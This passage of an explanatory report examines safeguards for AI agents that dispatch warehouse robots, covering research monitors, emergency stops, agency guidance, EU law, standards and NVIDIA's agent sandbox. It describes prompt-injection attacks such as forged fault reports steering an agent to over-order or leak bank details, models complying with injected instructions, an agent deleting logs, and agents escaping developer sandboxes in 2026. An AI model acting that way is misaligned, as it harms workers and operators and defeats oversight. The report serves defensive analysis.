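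The remaining failures came from missing or inappropriate formulas. In some trials, for instance, the second model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. Removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attackers' success rate in the office-building tests from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The researchers also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot. All 35 attacks worked without it and none worked with it, while all ten safe tasks went ahead. By the rule for clean trials, zero successes in 35 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 8%. These attacks were five versions each of seven requests, so they provide weaker evidence than 35 independent trials would. Ten safe tasks are too few to show that RoboGuard rarely blocks useful work.

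One trial with this robot shows how much RoboGuard depends on sensors. The researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a formula that kept it from approaching. If a pallet hides the technician from the camera, RoboGuard won't add that formula, and she depends on the scanner and the brakes.

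### Checks while the robot is moving

A plan that is safe when a robot starts can become dangerous while the robot carries it out. Qin and colleagues designed a control layer that keeps working after it approves an action. It checks each request, monitors the movement, handles recovery from failures, lets people intervene and records the result. It can also modify a request. In a space shared with people, for example, it might let a robot arm pick up an object, but with less speed and force. If someone then comes too close, the robot pauses until they have left.

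The researchers tested this design only in simulation, with an arm on a mobile base. In 1,000 trials of each method, it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, as did two simpler filters, one of them modelled on RoboGuard. After movement had started, the full design detected 61.3% of new violations, while the simpler filters had no way to detect any.

That last figure depends mostly on an assumption. The researchers set the monitor's chance of detecting a violation at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the simulated environment, for an average of 0.6. When they set it to 1 everywhere, the detection rate rose to 96.4%. The experiment shows that monitoring during a movement can find problems that an earlier check can't, but not how many a real monitor would find.

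The detection rate for people who came too close was only 24.8%. The monitor was designed to respond to them only in the environment designated as shared with people. In the warehouse, such a monitor would not respond to a technician who walked into an aisle marked "robots only". The independent safety controller should therefore detect people in every aisle, whatever the label. Qin and colleagues recommend leaving the fastest reactions to the robot's controller or to hardware.

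*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the earlier step of converting written safety rules into a form that a robot can apply. Its example is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. A language model extracts the type of hazard, the substances, the relevant actions (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check, the severity and the response. A compiler turns these fields into a monitor that compares each proposed action with the current contents of the containers and can allow, modify or block the action.

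A warehouse could treat a rule such as "never raise a load with someone under the lift" the same way. The monitor would check the rule only when the robot proposed to raise the lift, and would block the movement if a person was in the area below. This would require a reliable sensor for that area, which isn't part of the written rule.

In LabGuard's main result, unsafe events fell from 39.5% with monitors that an untuned language model built from the rules to 23.8% with monitors built by the tuned version, which also used fixed rules to recognise substances. The result doesn't compare robots with and without protection.

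Yang and colleagues ran a separate test that gives a better idea of what LabGuard misses, replaying 70 unsafe situations and 30 safe ones. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe situations. It would have caught 13 more if the rules had been translated perfectly. The other 16 needed types of monitor that it didn't have, such as one that tracks the heat from a reaction, so a better language model alone wouldn't catch them.

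Simple limits on movement prevented most violations in another test, in which a deliberately weak controller poured liquids. On its own, a filter on position, joint angles and speed cut the average number of violations per attempt from 2.8 to 0.9. The full system cut it to 0.6. Even with the full system, the robot completed only 40% of the attempts, up from 10%. All these tests took place in simulation.

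### A safe movement may still be unauthorised

A safety check would not stop a robot that a thief sends to photograph a locked cage, because nobody is in danger.

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose a separate check for such cases. An authorised person approves a structured description of the job, and software then signs it with a cryptographic key. The description names the robot, lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, and sets an expiry time. For conveyor 7, it might allow robot 3 to enter aisle 7 and photograph the drive pulley within the next 15 minutes. The agent can choose a route, but it can't add the cage to the list.

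AuthGuard-R also records where each piece of information came from. In the paper's main example, a hospital robot has been assigned to deliver medicine to Station 101, but its camera reads a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, and the robot can tell its operator about it, but only a newly signed mission can change the destination. The robot moves only if the action passes both AuthGuard-R's check and a separate safety check.

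| What the robot is about to do | Safety check | Authority check |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph conveyor 7 with the aisle clear | Pass | Pass |
| Photograph the locked cage with the aisle clear | Pass | Fail |
| Enter aisle 7 while the technician is too close | Fail | Pass |

Chepuri and Srivastava constructed 11 physically safe but unauthorised actions to show that a safety check alone can miss them. The check passed all 11, as they intended. Adding AuthGuard-R blocked all 11 and still allowed seven legitimate actions.

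Another test of AuthGuard-R used prompt injection against two language models that were planning robot tasks. Across 240 trials, the models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with about a fifth of the attacks, while Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, complied with 83% of one set and 60% of another.

AuthGuard-R can enforce only the restrictions in the signed mission, so it can't detect that somebody forgot one. In an early run, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the encoded rule left out that condition, and AuthGuard-R allowed an unnecessary return. It rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition.

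The warehouse would have the same problem when deciding who signs missions. If software automatically signed a mission to any location named in a fault report, the thief's report would produce a valid mission to the cage. The company could exclude the cage from automatic missions and require the supervisor to sign any exception. It would also have to check the robot's position independently, because a robot that mistakes one aisle for another can pass the authority check in the wrong place. Chepuri and Srivastava haven't yet connected AuthGuard-R to a robot or a full robot simulator.

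### Choosing a safe way to stop

A safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without hurting anyone. For a small wheeled robot on a level floor, that usually means standing still with the brakes on, but the safe state is harder to identify for other machines.

Engineers classify machine stops by what happens to the power. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A Category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on so the motors can hold their position.

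Suppose the warehouse buys a mobile lift to carry replacement motors. If only the lift's own motor holds up the load, cutting the power could drop it. A brake that springs shut when the power fails would hold the load in place. If something goes wrong, the lift should stop travelling, keep the load still and lower it only when the area below is clear, because lowering it automatically could crush someone.

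Cutting power can be dangerous when a robot balances on legs or two wheels. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a walking humanoid will fall if its power is cut, possibly causing more harm than the original hazard. It might be safer for the robot to kneel or sit before switching off, but that requires working motors and balance control. According to MIT Technology Review, an IEEE study group identified stability as the main safety problem for humanoids. ISO is drafting requirements for industrial robots that may become unstable without power.

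The emergency stop lets a person halt the robot when they see a danger that the other layers have missed. It shouldn't depend on the agent, the company's network or a remote server. The agent should also have no tool for resetting it, because before the robot moves again, someone needs to find out why the button was pressed. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes Melonee Wise, chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics at the time, telling a trade-show audience that the industry lacked even a basic emergency-stop capability.

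A robot may stop somewhere unsafe, such as in front of a fire exit, so staff need a way to move it by hand or drive it at very low speed. Attackers may try to keep a robot stopped by sending false warnings. The company should still let the robot stop on a doubtful warning, but require an authenticated person to decide what happens next. It should also investigate repeated stops.

### Lost connections and remote updates

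A robot that drives through a warehouse will sometimes lose its wireless connection. It can't receive a stop command while disconnected, so it needs a built-in safe response. One common safeguard is a watchdog, a timer that checks for regular messages from the control system. If the messages stop, the robot slows to a halt by itself.

The stopping-distance calculation has to include the timer's delay. If the warehouse robot waits half a second before it treats the connection as lost, it travels 0.75 m in that time and another 0.56 m while braking, for a total of 1.31 m. A shorter timer reduces the distance but causes more unnecessary stops. The scanner and brakes work without the network, so the robot shouldn't have to wait for the timer before stopping for a person in the aisle.

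AuthGuard-R refuses ordinary actions when its check is unavailable. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a small set of emergency actions beforehand, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or returning to a marked safe position. Each action needs strict conditions. For example, driving back to a safe position could be dangerous if the scanner has failed. A robot that reconnects after losing its connection should also discard old movement commands, since the aisle may no longer be clear.

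A remote update can change a robot's behaviour. For example, if an update raises the top speed from 1.5 to 2 m/s, the stopping distance grows from 0.86 to 1.4 m, and a safety zone sized for the old speed may be too small.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied updates to the software modules that give robots their skills. They check whether a new version works with the existing software, stays within policy, behaves acceptably and can still recover from failures. The new version runs first in a sandbox and then in shadow mode, where the system compares its decisions with those of the current version but doesn't let it control the robot.

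In a simulation of six rounds of updates to a robot arm, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks when each version was installed directly, but the share of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the staged process, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. Shadow mode exposed 40% of the faults that the sandbox alone had missed. Returning to the previous version worked in 79.8% of cases where behaviour worsened after activation, so a company can't rely on reversing an update as its only protection.

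The warehouse should install updates while a robot is parked and unloaded, and try them on one robot before the rest. It should keep the safety controller's software and limits separate, so that a new navigation skill can't change them. Any update that affects speed, weight, sensors or braking should trigger a new stopping test.

### From simulation to the warehouse floor

Simulation lets a tester create a thousand near-collisions without hurting anyone, but its results depend on the physical values it uses. If the simulated robot brakes at 2 m/s² but the real one brakes at only 1 m/s² on a dusty floor, the real robot needs 1.43 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, instead of the simulated 0.86 m. It would hit a technician standing one metre away, even with the same plan, code and reaction time as in the simulation.

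The warehouse should measure the real robot's stopping distance, using a soft dummy in place of a person. The tests should include the heaviest permitted load, worn tyres, a low battery, the most slippery floor and a partly blocked scanner. The tester should record the longest stopping distance as well as the average, because one unusually slow stop can injure someone. The tester should also check that the robot still stops for an obstacle with the agent turned off and the network disconnected.

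Real-world trials can miss problems that appear in simulation. RoboGuard blocked every attack on the real robot but not in simulation, where the researchers could generate harder situations. The warehouse can use simulation to look for dangerous combinations, then reproduce the most important ones on the floor at low speed. If a real stop takes longer than the simulation predicted, the engineers should correct the simulation and repeat the tests that used the old value.

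## What do laws, official guidance and technical standards require?

A warehouse in the European Union that runs a maintenance agent and a robot faces three kinds of rules. Laws such as the EU's AI Act are binding, and authorities can fine companies that break them. Ignoring official guidance carries no penalty, though a judge or an insurer may later ask why a company did so. Technical standards are specifications that experts agree on through bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Following them is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. As of December 2026, guidance contains the most detailed official advice on agents, and standards contain the most detailed requirements for robots. Few rules of any kind cover how an agent gives orders to a robot.

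### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the fullest official advice for organisations that use agents, but it creates no legal duties. The Australian Signals Directorate published it on 1 May 2026 with the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and two US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

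The agencies sort the risks into five categories. One is privilege risk, which comes from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the payments.

Design and configuration risks come from decisions made before launch, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts up. A support agent might then keep relying on an old approval after an attacker has compromised one of its components. Behaviour risks include shortcuts, deception and manipulation by outsiders. In an example from the agencies, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to apply one and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its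 permissions allow it, although the insider has no authority to ask for this.

Structural risks arise from the connections between agents. One agent may invent a result that the next accepts as true, or agents may hand a vague task back and forth until the system runs out of capacity. Accountability risks appear afterwards, when several agents have contributed to a bad payment and no single log records every step. The categories overlap. If an agent orders forty motors because of a forged report, the order involves both excessive access and manipulated behaviour, and if the agent used the supervisor's login, accountability is also a problem.

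The agencies arrange their recommended controls by stage.

| Stage | Main recommendations | What the warehouse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent, a registry of approved agents, and points where a person can interrupt | Refuse orders from any agent missing from the registry |
| Development | Sandbox tests, simulated attacks, approved tools and a way to restore earlier versions | Replay forged fault reports against a dummy supplier |
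| Deployment | Access that grows in phases, limits the agent can't override, and a default of stopping when unsure | Let the agent draft orders before it can place them |
| Operation | Continuous monitoring, a permission check for every request, and human approval of high-impact actions | Have the supervisor approve payments to new suppliers |

Some details are stricter than common practice. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Agents have no write access to logs, and deleting an audit record requires a person's approval. The agent proves its identity again before each privileged call.

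The agencies offer no measurements of how well these controls work, and at least one control looks doubtful. They suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review one another's work didn't reliably make teams safer. The agencies also warn that gaps in current evaluations can leave "reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible".

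That helps explain their most restrictive advice, that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also tell organisations to consider simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process. Organisations should begin deployment with clearly defined low-risk tasks and expand in steps. Until security practices and standards mature, they should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

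The guidance does not precisely define a low-risk task, but it tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By those criteria, summarising fault reports and ordering a returnable $180 belt are low-risk. Sending a robot into an aisle where people work is harder to justify as low-risk. Read literally, the guidance would keep the warehouse from giving its agent a tool that can do this.

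The agencies haven't withdrawn their advice to keep agents to low-risk work, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred organisations back to it in further advice on agents on 24 July 2026. The agencies note that agents operate in critical infrastructure and defence, but wide use doesn't show that the risks are under control. The guidance also includes controls for high-stakes actions, which is consistent with the advice because some of those controls are meant to stop an agent from drifting into riskier work.

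### What NIST has published, and what it hasn't

NIST's documents now use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", as an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires. The new term doesn't mean that the documents cover a different or more capable technology.

Under NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which CAISI launched in February, NIST produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, works to remove barriers to shared protocols, and researches agent security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work, so it has no requirements for vendors to comply with.

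The paper on agent identity is at an early stage too. Booth and colleagues took comments on it from 5 February to 2 April 2026. They asked how to identify agents, prove their authority, limit their access, record their actions and contain prompt injection. They proposed a laboratory demonstration with existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. The three suggested uses were office work, security analysis and software development, none of which involves physical machinery. The first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as one a supplier might send to negotiate with the warehouse's agent.

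The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, offers a summary of the responses on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but has yet to publish the draft project description.

NIST's third project would adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems, and many private companies choose to. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline. An assessor could use an overlay for a single agent to determine how "least privilege" applies when a model chooses the steps.

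| NIST work | Published by late 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and authorisation | Concept paper, summary of comments and two blog posts | Project description and practice guide |
| Overlay for a single agent | A concept paper for the whole overlay project | Draft overlay |
| Overlay for multiple agents | The same concept paper | Draft overlay |
| Incident practices for training and testing | Version 1.0 | Later revisions |

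NIST had hoped to issue its first draft overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it released only an annotated outline for predictive AI. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The agent overlays don't exist yet, so vendors can't truthfully claim to comply with them.

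In the meantime, the blog posts contain some usable advice. In an August post, NIST staff mentioned "flight plans", which set out an agent's actions for approval, as one way to reduce the number of requests people have to review. This fits the six agencies' advice as long as a company still requires individual approval for each high-impact action. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October (Booth, 2026).

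*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) is the most complete of the new US documents. It sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit deployers. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. This might have changed events at OpenAI, whose agents reached the internet a day after tests resumed.

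The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits. Their examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised use of physical actuators, the parts that make a machine move. An agent that opens an account with a new supplier because the usual one is out of stock could cause a control incident. Prompt injection doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident, because the attacker instructed the agent. The warehouse should therefore record hijackings as ordinary security incidents, because the forty motors might never appear in its figures if it recorded only control incidents.

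### Which EU laws reach the agent and the robot

Three EU regulations matter most here. The AI Act covers AI models and systems, the Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected hardware and software. Most of their duties fall on the company that makes or sells the product.

| Law and duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
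| AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: main requirements | 11 December 2027 |

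The two postponements come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on it in May 2026.

The AI Act treats the model and the agent separately. A developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to companies that build on it. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it against attacks, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The warehouse takes on none of these duties by using the model.

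Whether the agent itself counts as high-risk depends on its job. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating work according to people's individual behaviour, but not ordering belts. If the warehouse used the agent to assign repairs based on how quickly each technician worked, it would probably have to arrange human oversight, keep the agent's logs for at least six months and inform its workers.

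An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs assessment by an outside body. The 2024 text defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people. A robot maker could argue that an agent choosing destinations isn't a safety component, because the scanner and brakes protect people whatever the destination. That argument is weaker if the robot relies on the agent to keep it out of occupied aisles. But under the May deal as announced, these rules would no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to add AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead.

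The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and covers software much more fully. Safety controls must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks as well as faults. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space. An outside body must assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. This requirement may apply to a robot that uses a neural network to detect people, but it does not apply to one that uses an ordinary laser scanner. The wording leaves it unclear whether the requirement covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

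The Regulation also provides for a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machines, who can remotely stop a machine, start it or move it to a safe position. It provides no corresponding role for an AI agent that decides where the machine should go and why.

The Cyber Resilience Act could cover the robot and any agent software that a vendor sells for installation on the warehouse's servers. Manufacturers already have to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A service that runs entirely on the vendor's computers is generally outside the Act unless a product cannot work without it. A harness that the warehouse writes for its own use is also generally outside the Act, because nobody places it on the market.

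From December 2027, manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Prompt injection makes this requirement hard to meet for AI agents. If David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is right that it may never be possible to rule out prompt injection, every agent has a known weakness. A manufacturer's best argument is probably that other controls keep the weakness from being useful to an attacker, for example by refusing any order to an address that isn't on an approved list. Regulators and courts haven't settled whether such controls are enough to comply.

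### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Act's first enforcement test concerns the agents that broke out of developers' tests in 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

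In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Formal investigations could open that month, though the decision might slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An information request is not an accusation, and a formal investigation would not establish that either company broke the law.

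Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argue that the incidents fall under its exemption for research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. OpenAI can make this argument fairly easily about the unreleased research model behind most of its intrusion, but the argument is weaker for any model already on the market.

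The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Agents that escaped from a sandbox fit that definition poorly, even though they attacked real companies, so the exclusion may still apply.

The Commission's better argument is based on the duties for models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If pre-release testing were always exempt, the word "development" would add very little to this duty. The companies could answer that the duty begins only once a model is on the market. The text supports both readings, so the outcome may depend on which models took part in each incident. Either decision would leave the warehouse's own duties unchanged, but it would affect how much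 a deployer can rely on public authorities to check what happens during a developer's tests.

### Robot and industrial security standards

EU law states safety goals in general terms and leaves much of the engineering detail to standards. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, manufacturers that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

| Standard | What an assessor checks | Does it foresee a general AI model directing the machine? |
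|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Stopping, safety functions, guarding and contact forces | No |
| ISO 3691-4, driverless industrial trucks | Braking, detection of people and operating zones | No |
| IEC 62443, industrial control security | Accounts, network separation, software integrity and secure development | No, it would treat the agent as another software user |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that balance actively (in preparation) | Stability and safe behaviour when a robot could fall | It focuses on stability rather than on who gives the orders |

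ISO 10218 has two parts. The first requires robot manufacturers to measure, among other things, how far an arm moves after a stop command. The second requires the integrators who install the robots to assess the whole workplace and measure the pressure of any permitted contact with people. The 2025 edition added requirements for security against attacks that could affect safety.

The standard applies to programmable arms, whether fixed or on a mobile base, so it doesn't cover the warehouse's wheeled camera robot. ISO 3691-4 is a closer match, although it was written for load-carrying vehicles. A buyer should ask which standard a vendor has used for each machine, because a certificate for an arm doesn't cover the vehicle underneath it.

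Robot standards often express reliability as a performance level, from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for detecting people, means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a robot that runs all year, this gives

8,760 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.9%

or less than a 1% chance of such a failure in a year. The figure describes how often the safety function itself fails dangerously. It doesn't include the chance that an agent sends the robot to the wrong place, and an engineer couldn't easily add that, because an attacker who finds a working injection can use it every day.

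IEC 62443, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, divides an industrial site into zones of equipment with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. Its four security levels describe the threat a zone should withstand, from accidental misuse at level 1 to a well-funded group with specialist skills at level 4. The warehouse might put its office software in one zone and its robots in another, and allow only dispatch requests to cross. An assessor could confirm that the agent has its own account and that nobody else can send requests through the connection. If the agent were hijacked, dispatch requests sent through its account would still meet all these conditions.

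ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for robots that can fall when they lose power, should eventually help buyers judge whether a humanoid can stop safely. Buyers would still have to examine how an agent chooses the robot's tasks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI in safety functions more generally but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

### Where the software rules and machine rules fail to meet

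Suppose the agent sends robot 3 to photograph the pulley while the technician kneels beside the open drive of conveyor 7. Following the six-agency guidance, the warehouse has given the agent its own identity, limited its permissions and logged the call. An assessor using IEC 62443 has approved the connection to the robot's zone, and the robot's braking and scanner meet the machine standard. Even with all these measures in place, the robot still drives towards the technician, with only its scanner and brakes to protect her.

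None of these assessments has to cover whether the agent should have sent the robot at that moment. The security assessor treats the dispatch as a valid request, and the machine assessor treats the destination as an external input. Only the company that connected the agent to the robot, in this case the warehouse, is in a position to check the combination.

The rules also differ on what should happen when a check stops working. Refusing every request is usually safest for an agent's purchases, but under IEC 62443 a security measure must not interrupt essential functions, such as operating a plant's safety equipment. If the warehouse sent every robot command through one policy engine and blocked them all during a fault, it could block a command to move a robot away from a fire exit. The warehouse therefore needs separate rules for starting a movement and for making a robot safe.

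The rules on updates leave another gap. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates or increases a danger, and it requires certain new protective measures. Raising the robot's speed so much that it needs a new scanner system could qualify. Updating the agent's model probably wouldn't, even if the agent then sent robots into busy aisles twice as often, because nobody has altered the robot.

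The six agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that analysts can apply to security at the same time, and which could help close these gaps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury or the theft of data. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and identify when it would be dangerous to give each command, withhold it or give it at the wrong time.

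The analysts would find that the command "send robot 3 to conveyor 7" is dangerous while the drive cover is off, whether the agent, a thief or the supervisor sends it. They could then require a switch on the cover that closes aisle 7 to robots, and dispatch software that refuses the command until the technician has replaced the cover and confirmed that she has left. The warehouse can test this by taking off the cover and trying to send a robot from every account with permission to send one.

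## What do vendors say their platforms control from testing to robots?

The chipmaker NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, a little over two months after Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents. *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (Gibson, 2026) includes much of the launch text, in which NVIDIA promises security "from agent testing to deployment" and control over software, computing hardware and robotics systems.

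NVIDIA calls the platform a reference design, a plan that other companies can build from, and customers can adopt its parts separately. The main parts are OpenShell, open-source software that runs agents inside sandboxes, and Sentry, a monitor that runs on separate hardware. A related NVIDIA package, NemoClaw, sets up OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, inside OpenShell. NemoClaw's manual is much more specific than the launch text about what OpenShell blocks and allows.

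### What OpenShell checks

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page describes four components. The agent and any code it writes run in a sandbox. A supervisor outside the agent's process checks each request that leaves the sandbox. A gateway manages the sandboxes and policies for a whole company, and a policy prover works out what a policy permits.

The deployer writes the rules in a policy file, a text file that staff can store and review the way they do code. According to NVIDIA's overview of OpenShell, the rules on files and processes lock when the sandbox starts, while the rules on network destinations and AI models can change as the agent runs. The warehouse agent can therefore be given a new place to send data partway through a job, but not access to a new folder.

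The network is closed by default. Each entry in the policy file allows connections to one destination, and can limit which program may connect and what kind of request it may make. The entries for the warehouse might look like this, where GET requests read data and POST requests send it.

| Destination | Program that may connect | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records | Records program | GET /reports, POST /notes |
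| Usual supplier | Ordering program | GET /stock, POST /orders |
| Robot fleet software | Dispatch program | POST /robots/3/missions |

NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* explains how OpenShell enforces the second column. OpenShell gets the identity of the connecting program from the kernel, not from the program itself, and computes a hash of the program file on first use. If the agent later replaces the ordering program with a script of its own, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell refuses the connection.

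The agent holds a placeholder, never the supplier's real key. The supervisor substitutes the real key only after the request has passed its checks.

### One order through OpenShell and Sentry

Suppose the warehouse runs its agent on a server with both systems, and the agent is handling the slipping belt on conveyor 7. The harness first sends the fault report to the model. OpenShell routes this request, so the agent can't switch to an unapproved model or see the approved model's key.

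On its way to the model, the request passes through a BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is in effect a network card with its own processors and software. NVIDIA (2026) says in its launch post that these cards are on a server's only path to the model in Vera Rubin systems, which are large data-centre installations. Sentry runs on the card and can inspect both the harness's request and the model's answer.

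The model outputs a tool call for one belt, and the harness starts the ordering program. The supervisor confirms the program, the supplier's address and the type of request, then adds the key. Sentry verifies the agent's identity and applies its own access policy. Because Sentry runs on separate hardware, an attacker who took over the server's operating system, and the supervisor with it, would still have to get past Sentry. OpenShell logs what the agent did. Sentry records the requests with what NVIDIA calls attested telemetry, which includes evidence of the device that produced each record.

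Suppose the contractor's forged report leads the agent to order forty motors. The program, supplier and type of request are the same as before. The rules in NemoClaw's manual match a web request's method and path or, for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, the names of the tool and its parameters. The quantity is in the body of the order, which these rules don't check, so OpenShell would deliver this order too. It is unclear from the launch text whether Sentry's policies can read a quantity.

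The warehouse can get around this by putting the limit in the URL path. Its purchasing software could offer a route such as /orders/one-belt, which always orders a single belt for delivery to the warehouse, and the policy file could allow only that route. Robot dispatch needs similarly restricted routes. Permission for /robots/3/missions lets the agent send robot 3 anywhere, including the locked cage, whereas permission for /robots/3/inspect/conveyor-7 lets the agent send it only to conveyor 7.

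If the forged report instead contains an instruction to send the supplier's bank details to an unknown server, OpenShell by default blocks the connection and asks an operator whether to allow it. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the server to the sandbox's policy, where it stays through restarts until someone destroys and rebuilds the sandbox. A single careless approval would therefore leave the server open to every later job in that sandbox.

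NVIDIA says that model output cannot influence enforcement outside the agent's process. This is true of the supervisor's checks, but the agent could still influence enforcement indirectly, because it decides which requests reach the operator, and the operator can change the rules.

### Settings that open the sandbox

How much OpenShell controls depends heavily on its settings. If an entry in the policy file doesn't specify a protocol, OpenShell checks the address, port and program, then passes the contents along without inspecting them. NemoClaw's ready-made settings for npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, work this way to avoid a compatibility problem. Its settings for Outlook give the agent access to email, and those for GitHub let it read and change code.

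NemoClaw's "Personal" tier is the most permissive. It lets every program in the sandbox connect to almost any address on ports 80 and 443, which carry most web traffic, without further approval. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted personal work with trusted data. Restrictions on files and processes still apply, and managed credentials are still protected, but a program could send the bank details to almost any address.

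The manual discloses all this and explains what can go wrong if the user relaxes each setting. A buyer who hears that a product "runs in OpenShell" still doesn't know whether its network is closed, so they should ask for the policy file.

### Which parts can run on a robot?

NVIDIA says OpenShell works in local, cloud and air-gapped environments (those with no outside connection), and that others can extend it to Arm and Intel processors. Many robots carry a small Linux computer with an Arm processor, so a planning agent on a robot could probably run inside OpenShell, though the robot's maker would need to confirm support for its computer. OpenShell would control files, programs and connections there, but it would allow a dangerous movement command if an approved program sent it to an approved address.

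Sentry needs a BlueField-4, a card that NVIDIA describes inside data-centre servers. A small wheeled robot with a camera has nowhere to put one. Sentry could monitor the robot's agent only while the agent's requests pass through a data centre that has the cards, so it could not monitor the agent during a lost wireless connection. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes Sentry as optional. A company that uses the platform without it has no monitor on separate hardware.

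NVIDIA addresses the safety of the machines themselves in a separate product line, Halos for Robotics, announced in June 2026. It offers Halos Core for IGX, its computer for industrial machines, with either Linux alone or Linux plus QNX OS for Safety, an operating system for safety-critical equipment. It also offers an "Outside-In Safety Blueprint". In robotics, "outside-in" usually means watching the robot from sensors fixed in the building, which could help when a pallet hides a technician from the robot's own camera. Both products were in early access when announced, so buyers have reason to treat them as unfinished.

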